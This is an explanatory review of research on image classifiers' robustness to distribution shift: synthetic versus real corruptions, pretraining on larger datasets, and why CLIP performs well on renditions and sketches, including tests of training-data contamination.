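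Results on ImageNet-C predicted well which models would do better on these photographs, but the gains on real blur were much smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on artificial blur, almost three times as much as on real blur. Across the nine models without adversarial training, each point gained on artificial blur corresponded to about a third of a point on real blur.

One likely reason is that real blurry photographs are difficult in other ways too. They may be dark, badly framed or taken from far away, and a model that has learned to ignore blur still has to handle these problems. ImageNet-C, by contrast, adds blur to clear photographs. Artificial blur may also be more uniform than real blur, which would make it easier to train a network to handle.

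### What 1,000 photographs can settle

The standard error of an error rate *p* measured on *n* photographs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.587 \times 0.413}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points for ResNet-50. If two models were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.2 points. The 7-point gain from DeepAugment with AugMix is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Speckle noise lowered the error by only 1.8 points, which chance could easily produce.

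A paired test would be more precise, because all the models were tested on the same photographs. It counts only the photographs that one model got right and the other got wrong. If model A alone is right on *a* photographs and model B alone on *b*, the difference is statistically clear when (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*) is greater than about 2. Suppose A is 2 points better, which is 20 photographs. If *a* is 60 and *b* is 40, the result is 20/√100 = 2, which is borderline. If *a* is 110 and *b* is 90, the result is 20/√200 ≈ 1.4, and the difference could well be chance. Hendrycks and colleagues do not publish these counts.

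The correlation of 0.94 makes the ranking look more certain than it is. DeepAugment, ResNet-152, AugMix and ImageNet-21K pretraining are within 0.6 points of each other on real blur, a difference of six photographs, although their errors on artificial blur range from 54% to 59%. These four models could easily rank differently on another 1,000 photographs.

Real Blurry Images also lacks a comparison group of sharp photographs of the same 100 classes, collected from Flickr in the same way. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 even though it was meant to change nothing, so some of the errors on Real Blurry Images probably have nothing to do with blur, and a comparison group would show how many. Without one, ResNet-50's lower error on real blur than on artificial blur does not show that real blur is easier. The two sets also have different classes, and nobody has matched the strength of the blur.

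Blurs are also only four of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Real Blurry Images cannot show whether artificial noise, snow or fog predicts real-world failures, so calling ImageNet-C as a whole a proxy for real-world robustness goes well beyond the evidence. The same team's storefront test is a counterexample. DeepAugment has a lower mean corruption error than AugMix on ImageNet-C (60.4 compared with 65.3), but on storefronts in France it raised ResNet-50's error while AugMix lowered it.

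### Renditions and the choice of models

The reply to Taori and colleagues also drew on ImageNet-R, where synthetic augmentation clearly improves accuracy on unaltered pictures. Taori and colleagues then checked whether robustness to corruptions or adversarial attacks predicts effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Across all non-standard models, the correlations were weak, at 0.35 for corruptions and 0.30 for adversarial attacks. But the correlation for corruptions rose to 0.76 when they excluded models with adversarial training or extra data, leaving only those with other robustness interventions.

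The difference between 0.35 and 0.76 does not have to mean that corruption robustness is worth less in the larger group. Suppose that a model's effective robustness on renditions is

$$\rho_{\text{renditions}} = k\,\rho_{\text{corruptions}} + u$$

where *k* is a fixed number and *u* stands for everything else that helps or hurts on renditions, such as having seen cartoons in training. If *u* is unrelated to corruption robustness, then

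$$r^2 = \frac{k^2 s^2}{k^2 s^2 + v^2}$$

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of corruption robustness among the models and *v* is the spread of *u*. With *k* and *s* unchanged, *r* falls from 0.76 to 0.35 if *v*² becomes about ten times as large. Adding the models trained on Instagram pictures could have such an effect, because their success on renditions probably has little to do with noise or blur. Real models will not fit this formula exactly, but it explains how a relation can be useful within one group of models and nearly invisible in a mixed one.

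The correlation of 0.76 also needs some caution. Taori and colleagues chose the subgroup after seeing a trend in their plot. It includes the two networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which are far above the baseline on both tests. Their effective robustness is 14.2 and 13.2 points on ImageNet-C, even higher than on ImageNet-R. Two extreme cases can raise a correlation considerably, and Taori and colleagues do not report the correlation without them.

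Both teams can therefore be right about their own results. For someone choosing among augmentation methods for a network trained on ImageNet, the ImageNet-C score helps predict performance on blurry photographs and renditions. It is a poor guide to performance on new ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, or to how a network with more training data will compare with one that has better augmentation. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a specific synthetic shift may still predict a specific natural one. The combined evidence contradicts the stronger claims that synthetic methods cannot help on real pictures and that ImageNet-C tracks real-world robustness in general.

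### Choosing better corruptions

If some corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts better than others, a benchmark could include only those. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped corruptions by how much they overlap, then varied how many from each group a benchmark contains. They report that some of these selections predict robustness to natural shifts better than existing benchmarks do. This fits the results of Taori and colleagues, in which a plain average over many corruptions hid large differences between them. But a selection that predicts robustness to known natural shifts may not do so for new ones.

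### Real and artificial weather

More recent evidence comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian". In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes. The test images were Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium strength, and real street scenes from the ACDC dataset, taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

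Their score measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, calculated for each class and then averaged. The table shows how closely the models' scores under artificial conditions correlated with their scores under real ones.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
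| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions, because synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute. The other rows give reason to doubt this. Someone who needed a segmentation model for foggy roads would learn little from the artificial fog test. The poor result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

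Oddly, artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did. This may be because these correlations partly reflect how good each model is in general. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores without adjusting for performance on clear pictures, the same problem Taori and colleagues found in the earlier video study. The 0.759 from Agnihotri and colleagues therefore cannot be compared with the 0.24 for ImageNetV2, and an adjusted value would probably be lower.

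Two related benchmarks build on this result. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong overall correlation and the same weak ones for brightness and fog, but in nearly identical words, so it adds little independent confirmation. It treats even the weak correlations as support for using artificial corruptions instead of collecting real pictures. *DispBench* (2025), which Agnihotri also co-wrote, extends the conclusion to optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves from one video frame to the next. No comparable set of real images existed for that task, so the paper relies on what it calls "a safe assumption" that the correlation holds there too. That assumption needs to be tested separately, because the correlation varied so much between snow and fog within a single task.

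## Testing whether pretraining on more data helps

The last of the four claims that Hendrycks and colleagues tested is that pretraining on more data improves robustness. Of the two pretraining datasets they tried, one hardly reduced the error on ImageNet-R, while the other reduced it by more than half.

### The two results on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues tested models pretrained on two larger datasets. The smaller of the two was ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many labeled images as the usual ImageNet training set. They tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on the usual 1,000 classes. The larger dataset was about a billion Instagram pictures labeled with their hashtags. A ResNeXt-101 32×8d was pretrained on these pictures and then trained on ImageNet.

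The table gives error rates and gaps in percentage points. The last column is effective robustness, ρ, based on the same illustrative line through ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 as before.

| Network and pretraining | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 | −3.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, none | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.3 | −2.1 |
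| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 4.1 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 16.6 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the error on renditions by 1.1 points, barely more than chance could produce, and lowered the error on photographs by nearly as much. Instagram pretraining lowered the error on renditions by 33.3 points. (In the paper's text, the team gives this as 37.5%, which matches neither the difference in points nor the proportional reduction of 58%.) The best augmentation, DeepAugment with AugMix, lowered the same network's error by only 9.6 points.

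The ρ of 16.6 is rough. If ResNet-152's accuracy on photographs were 0.2 points lower or higher, ρ would be about 11 or 20, both clearly positive.

### Whether it was fair to set the Instagram result aside

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless list pretraining as a method that does not help on ImageNet-R. Their reason is that Instagram contains renditions, whereas ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude them. A network already trained on thousands of cartoons is not being tested on an unfamiliar kind of picture. They could not examine the Instagram pictures, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for that network. They therefore relied on ImageNet-21K, which they considered the better-controlled comparison.

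This is a good reason not to treat the 33-point gain as evidence that the network can handle unfamiliar styles, but a weaker reason for a minus sign in the summary table. Pretraining is supposed to help because varied data leaves fewer kinds of picture unfamiliar, and researchers can't test that explanation if they exclude a collection because it contains the relevant variety. ImageNet-21K has many more classes than the usual training set, but the same project collected it, so it probably adds little variety in style.

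The two tests also used different networks. A ResNeXt-101 has more than three times as many parameters as a ResNet-50 and may learn more from extra pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a ResNeXt-101 with ImageNet-21K or a ResNet-50 with Instagram, so they cannot separate the effect of the collection from that of the network.

How much ImageNet-21K pretraining helps on renditions seems to depend on the network. The finding that it hardly helps comes from one ResNet-50. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested vision transformers, the same pretraining raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 16 points, although part of that gain came with better accuracy on ordinary images.

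Results on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, provide some support for the team's caution. Instagram pretraining raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on it from 10.2% to 45.4%, so this pretraining helps with more than renditions. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4% but barely improved it on ImageNet-R, so pretraining on more photographs can evidently help with difficult photographs without helping with renditions such as cartoons.

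Reporting two separate findings would have been clearer. The first is that more labeled images from the ImageNet project did not help this ResNet-50 with renditions. The second is that a huge, uncurated collection from social media helped enormously, possibly because it contained renditions. Taori and colleagues describe the uncertainty in a similar way. The Instagram result may show what a network gains from social media pictures that include many renditions, few or none, or some number in between.

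### More pictures of the same kind

Robustness depends on more than the number of training pictures. In the test of 204 models, networks trained on Instagram pictures or JFT-300M did best on both rendition sets. But several networks trained on ImageNet-21K or on YFCC, a collection of 100 million Flickr pictures, had no effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

Taori and colleagues also tested the effect of the amount of data directly, by training networks on parts of ImageNet. In one experiment they kept all 1,000 classes but only 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32 of the images. In another they kept 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested every network on the same 125. Networks trained on less data were less accurate on both the original photographs and ImageNetV2, but their effective robustness did not change.

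This null result has limits. Any effect on ImageNetV2 is likely to be small, since even the Instagram networks had a ρ of only about 1.5 points on it. A random half of ImageNet also contains the same kinds of pictures as the whole, whereas a new collection usually adds new kinds. Taori and colleagues add that extra data may start to help only once a network has nearly reached its limit on ordinary images, and ImageNet may be too small to get a network to that point.

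Later results allow a similar check on renditions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists in an appendix the accuracy of networks trained on 10% to 100% of a set of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. With more data, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 5.0% to 21.6% on ImageNet-R. The five networks in between are all within one percentage point of a straight line drawn on the logit scale between the results for the smallest and largest training sets. Training on ten times as many photographs of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on both datasets without changing the relationship between the two accuracies.

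### How CLIP works

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, made the question of training data much more pressing. It learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, without a fixed list of classes.

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns text into a list of the same length. For each batch of captioned pictures during training, the networks learn to make each picture's list similar to its own caption's list and different from the lists of the other captions in that batch. Researchers call this training objective a contrastive loss.

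To classify a picture, one writes a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and chooses the class whose text is most similar to the picture. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, give the calculation. Write *f*(*x*) for the image encoder's output on picture *x*, *t*<sub>y</sub> for the text encoder's output on the text for class *y*, and cos for the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The probability of class *y* is

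$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,t_y)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,t_{y'})/\gamma\big)}$$

The number γ, which CLIP learns in training, controls how much small differences in cosine affect the class probabilities. If γ is 0.01, a class with a cosine of 0.30 gets about 150 times the probability of a class with a cosine of 0.25.

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labeled examples of the classes. In its announcement, *CLIP*, OpenAI reported that the model matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labeled training images, and that it closed the "robustness gap" by up to 75%.

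### CLIP on renditions and sketches

A fair comparison requires an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested twelve ResNet-50s in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*. The main layers of these networks learned from ImageNet's photographs without labels, and only the last layer was trained with labels. One of the networks, trained with a method called PCL, has almost exactly the same ImageNet accuracy as the version of CLIP that Huang and colleagues used. The table gives accuracies in percent and includes the ordinary ResNet-50 from the comparison of 48 networks.

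| Network | Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million from the web | 66.7 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| ResNet-50 with PCL | ImageNet | 66.8 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 36.2 | 24.1 |

ImageNet-Sketch allows the cleaner comparison because it has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy fell 20.6 points from photographs to sketches, while the PCL network's fell 47.8. CLIP also recognized almost twice as many sketches as the ordinary ResNet-50, though its accuracy on photographs was about ten points lower.

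CLIP's accuracy is higher on ImageNet-R (74.0%) than on ImageNet (66.7%), but this does not mean that renditions are easier for it to classify than photographs, because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. The PCL network's 18.0% is probably so low partly because its predictions could be any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore the better comparison on ImageNet-R, where CLIP is about twice as accurate.

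CLIP's advantage extends beyond renditions. Fang and colleagues note that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs, while CLIP models lose about 6. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, and higher relative robustness on all of those shifts except ImageNetV2. On other shifts, CLIP models generally did no better than the corresponding standard models.

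### Separating language from data

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images based on earlier subsampling experiments, including the one by Taori and colleagues, and tested the other four.

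To study captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both a caption and a class label. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet included their web addresses. They used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training photographs, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text included the class name for 94% of the photographs.

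They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and the same encoder on the labels. Training on captions was a much less efficient way to learn ImageNet's classes than training on labels, so the fair comparison for the CLIP model is a network trained on fewer labeled photographs, with similar ImageNet accuracy. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
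|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the photographs | 29.3 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all photographs | 31.5 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the photographs | 33.8 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 60% of the photographs | 41.2 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Labels, all photographs | 48.7 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

A label-trained network with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 12% on ImageNet-R and 4% on ImageNet-Sketch. The network trained on captions scored 10.9% and 2.7%, so captions gave no advantage on either rendition set. They did seem to help on ObjectNet, by about two points. The network in the fourth row used a fixed text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. It was more accurate overall, but its accuracy on renditions was still close to what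 would be expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

In another variant, the team replaced every caption with a template containing the class name. Compared with the network trained on labels, this one scored slightly higher on ImageNet, at 50.5%, but four points lower on ImageNet-R, at 17.4%. If anything, learning to match text made the network worse on renditions.

These experiments don't rule out a role for language, because ImageNet-Captions contains few renditions. Captions might help most when the pictures are varied, for example by linking a photograph and a cartoon of a lighthouse to the same word. A network trained almost entirely on photographs has little opportunity to learn such links. The networks were also far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, and captions might help only at a larger scale.

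### Varied pictures without a language model

Fang and colleagues partly addressed this objection with YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. They compared a CLIP model that had trained on these pictures and captions with a network that used no language model:

1. The network first learned from the pictures alone, using SimCLR, a method that makes a network give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture.
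2. The team searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet's classes. If it found exactly one class, it used that as the picture's label, and otherwise it discarded the picture. This left about 1.7 million pictures in 953 classes.
3. The network then trained as an ordinary classifier on these labels.

The CLIP model had an accuracy of 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. The network without a language model scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both had similar effective robustness, higher than that of networks trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images without class labels.

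The comparison suggests that a text encoder is unnecessary, although the labels still came from text in the titles and descriptions. The main results are averages over the shifted sets, so they do not show whether the two networks did equally well on renditions.

This result seems to conflict with the test by Taori and colleagues, in which some networks trained on YFCC had no effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The results probably differ because those networks were ImageNet classifiers that used YFCC's Flickr pictures as extra data, while Fang and colleagues' networks never trained on ImageNet.

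Fang and colleagues used only ImageNet as the ordinary test. Shi and colleagues later showed that this choice favors YFCC models, so Fang and colleagues may have overestimated how much robustness comes from the Flickr pictures. Their finding about language is more reliable, because in each of those experiments they compared networks trained on the same kind of pictures.

### Prompts and the contrastive loss

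The remaining two explanations are easier to dismiss. To test prompts, Fang and colleagues classified pictures with the same CLIP model using more than a hundred prompt variations. They used up to 80 templates, no template, or random words around the class name, and also varied the class names. Some choices raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random ones had the same effect.

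It may seem strange that random answers can raise effective robustness. Suppose the ordinary ResNet-50, which classifies 92.1% of the ImageNet-200 photographs and 36.1% of the renditions correctly, guesses at random on a fifth of all pictures. Its accuracy falls to

$$0.8 \times 92.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 73.8\%$$

on photographs and, by the same calculation, to about 29.0% on renditions. The illustrative line predicts only 7.6% on renditions for a network with 73.8% on photographs, so ρ rises from 0 to about 21 points. The exact figure is unreliable, but the direction of the effect is clear. Relative robustness, τ, reveals the problem, because it is −7.1.

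To test whether the contrastive loss explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues examined networks trained on ImageNet's photographs with this loss or similar methods. These networks had little or no effective robustness. Networks trained with a different method, MAE, were somewhat more robust, for reasons the researchers could not explain, but still far less robust than CLIP.

The twelve networks that Ozbulak and colleagues tested lead to a similar conclusion, although the training method made some difference. DINO had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, 75.1%, and scored 18.9% on ImageNet-R and 19.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. MoCo was slightly less accurate on ImageNet, at 74.4%, but scored 24.4% and 26.1% on the other two datasets. A gain of six or seven points from the same photographs is worthwhile, but even MoCo scored 20 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than CLIP ViT-B/16.

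### What fine-tuning does to the gain

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's training photographs can improve its accuracy on ImageNet, but usually makes it less robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared zero-shot CLIP models with fine-tuned versions on five natural shifts, and found that fine-tuning reduced effective robustness, though it remained significant. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

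*Interpreting CLIP* also confirms the result on captions. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, much like ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

Effective robustness can fall even when accuracy on shifted pictures does not. If fine-tuning raises accuracy on photographs by ten points and leaves accuracy on sketches unchanged, ρ falls because the line now predicts higher accuracy on sketches. Anyone deciding whether to fine-tune should therefore compare accuracy on sketches before and after, as well as ρ. Methods such as WiSE-FT, which blends a network's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, can limit the loss of effective robustness.

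A large gain from pretraining can remain after final training on ImageNet. The Instagram network also finished its training on ImageNet, and its error on renditions was still less than half that of the ResNeXt-101 without pretraining.

### Quantity and selection in larger collections

Later models have used far more data than CLIP did. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. For each model they calculated what share of the pictures it had classified correctly it got wrong after a change. ImageNet-R has no matching original photographs, so there they estimated this share from accuracy on ordinary and shifted images:

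$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_1 - \mathrm{acc}_2}{\mathrm{acc}_1}$$

They averaged the results over six kinds of change, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and geometric patterns laid over the picture. With *x* for the number of training images, the average failure rate in percent was roughly

$$55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

Ten times as much data was associated with a failure rate about 3 points lower, compared with about 13 points lower for ten times as many parameters. The larger models had usually trained on more data too (the correlation was 0.59). The formula for data does not adjust for model size, so some of the 3-point difference may be due to size.

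By the formula, going from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to a billion should lower the average failure rate by about 9 points. With Instagram pretraining, the failure rate of ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-R fell by almost 34 points, from 54.7% to 21.0%, calculated in the same way from Hendrycks and colleagues' error rates. The formula covers six kinds of change and many architectures, so it isn't a precise prediction for ImageNet-R. But the difference suggests that the content of the Instagram pictures mattered more than their number.

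Data selection also mattered in the newer models. The largest version of DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a carefully selected collection of images, had the lowest average failure rate, 10.3%. Two versions of SigLIP, an image-and-text model, came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as much data as DINOv2. Many CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts for their amount of data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of captioned images from the web.

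The paper's claim that scale without quality control offers minimal benefits is too strong for its own results. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in their training methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data selection.

### How much room is left

Huang and colleagues report 2026 scores for CLIP ViT-B/16 as published and with more than 20 test-time adaptation methods. These methods adjust a model's answers during the test, using only the unlabeled test pictures. The table gives percent accuracy for the method that did best on each rendition set and for one that failed badly on sketches.

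| Adaptation | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| TPS | 70.3 | 79.3 | 50.3 |
| OnZeta | 71.1 | 75.5 | 52.1 |
| BCA | 68.1 | 75.3 | 35.8 |

TPS makes altered copies of each test picture and adjusts the text encoder's description of the classes until the model's answers on the copies become more certain. OnZeta estimates how common each class is from the pictures it has already seen. Both methods also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by about four points, so a large part of their benefit is not specific to shifted images. BCA, which keeps updating its description of each class during the test, improved accuracy on ImageNet-R but lowered it by ten points on sketches.

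Even with the best method for each set, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 21% of ImageNet-R and 48% of ImageNet-Sketch. It is one of the smaller CLIP models, so larger ones probably make fewer errors on both sets. Nobody knows how many of the remaining errors a better model could avoid, because the tests contain some wrong labels and there are no human scores for comparison.

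## Checking whether the training data already contained the test's shift

Pictures collected from across the web may include millions of cartoons and sketches, so ImageNet-R may not be a distribution shift for a network trained on them. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains the kinds of images that were meant to be unfamiliar in the test. Contamination could explain much of why CLIP and the Instagram network do well on renditions.

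### Copies of test images

A training set may contain an exact copy of a test drawing, a slightly cropped or shifted copy, or other drawings in the same style. Deleting the copies leaves the other drawings, and a model can still learn from them what objects look like in that style.

Researchers can search for copies of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train an open version of CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) counted the test images whose embeddings from a CLIP image encoder were almost the same as those of a training image.

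| Test set | Images | Near duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Near duplicates in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

These copies have little effect on the scores. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with about 49% of all sketches. Leaving the duplicates out of the test would change its accuracy to

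$$\frac{0.494 - 0.031 \times 0.69}{1 - 0.031} \approx 0.488$$

which is a loss of only 0.6 points.

### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested a broader kind of overlap. They wanted a version of LAION that was no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet is. Write *s*(*t*, *x*) for the similarity of a test image *t* and a training image *x*, measured as the cosine between CLIP's descriptions of them. They removed a LAION image *x* if, for any test image *t*,

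$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

where *z* runs over ImageNet's training photographs. After this step, no LAION image was closer to a test drawing than the closest ImageNet photograph was.

They started from LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M with most of its internal duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training photographs with simple captions. They trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on each version of the data. The table gives accuracies in percent.

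| Images removed to match | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| Six test sets at once | 12.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

Removing 8.3 million images from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. CLIP still led by about 30 points after the removal, because an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to recognize only about 14% of the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the training images' similarity to the test sets cannot explain most of CLIP's performance.

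The weakness of this test is that it removed images individually rather than by style. If the test contains a sketch of a terrier, the rule removes other sketches of terriers but may keep a sketch of a horse, which can be less similar to the test image than a photograph of a terrier is. The team acknowledged that such sketches remained. Many of the remaining images were also just below the cutoff. For ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million remaining LAION images reached at least 90% of the cutoff, compared with 131,000 ImageNet photographs. That is 68 times as many, although the paper's text gives a range of 5 to 20 times. The pruned collection therefore matched ImageNet in how similar its closest image was to each drawing, but it had many more images that were fairly similar.

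### Sorting LAION by style

Mayilvahanan and several of the same colleagues addressed this weakness in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by removing renditions as a category. They used texture to identify them. An image counted as natural if it kept fine surface detail, even if it was blurry or had a fake background, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They labeled an image ambiguous if it had elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, or if it consisted mainly of text.

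One member of the team labeled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M. A rough classifier suggested a label for each image, and the annotator confirmed or changed it, so the suggestions may have influenced some decisions. Two other members relabeled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

The team used 13,000 of the labeled images to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. For the natural-image classifier, precision is the share of the images it labels natural that really are natural, and recall is the share of all natural images that it finds. Because even a small fraction of stray drawings could spoil the experiment, the team set the classifiers to 98% precision on one group of labeled images and accepted low recall. On another group, the natural-image classifier had 95% precision and 44% recall, and the rendition classifier had 98% precision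 and 41% recall.

This gave two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The remaining 64% of LAION-200M went into neither. LAION-Natural probably still contains some images that aren't natural. The classifier was tested on equal numbers of natural, rendition and ambiguous images, but more than half of LAION is natural, so the share of errors in LAION-Natural should be nearer 2% than 5%. That would still be about a million images, though many would be ambiguous rather than clear renditions. If they had any effect, they made the model trained on LAION-Natural look slightly better on renditions than it should.

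The same classifiers show that the earlier pruning, which removed images similar to all six test sets, left about three quarters of the clear renditions in LAION-200M. At the strict setting, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the dataset before the pruning and at least 6.4% after it.

Renditions also make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images. To test whether they matter, the team trained some ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled as natural images, and others on random subsets of ImageNet of the same size. The two groups of networks did not differ significantly on any test set. ImageNet-R is therefore still a real shift for networks trained on ImageNet alone.

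### CLIP without renditions

In the main experiment, the team trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on four collections of 57 million images each. One was LAION-Natural, and another was a random part of LAION-200M. The other two were copies of LAION-Natural with renditions replacing 13 million images in one and 16 million in the other.

They averaged the results over five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions. These are the ImageNet tests and sets from DomainNet, a collection with 345 classes in six styles, including clip art, paintings and quick doodles. They also used their classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind from the test sets. Of the 1,000 ImageNet-R images they had labeled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The table gives percent accuracy on the cleaned tests.

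| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| With 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| With 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random part of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was slightly better on natural images than the model trained on a random part of LAION, but less than half as accurate on renditions. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION as a whole. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural models had much less effective robustness, close to that of ResNets trained on ImageNet.

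LAION-Natural lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions, which complicates the comparison with the random part of LAION. An ambiguous image, such as a photograph with a large cartoon in it, might also help a model learn about cartoons. The two mixed collections address this problem because they contain clear renditions and almost no ambiguous images, yet training on them brought accuracy back to the level of ordinary LAION or above.

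The team did not check whether LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition show the same objects, so differences in subject matter could also explain the result. However, accuracy on natural test images fell slightly, when it should have risen if the renditions had helped mainly by adding objects missing from LAION-Natural.

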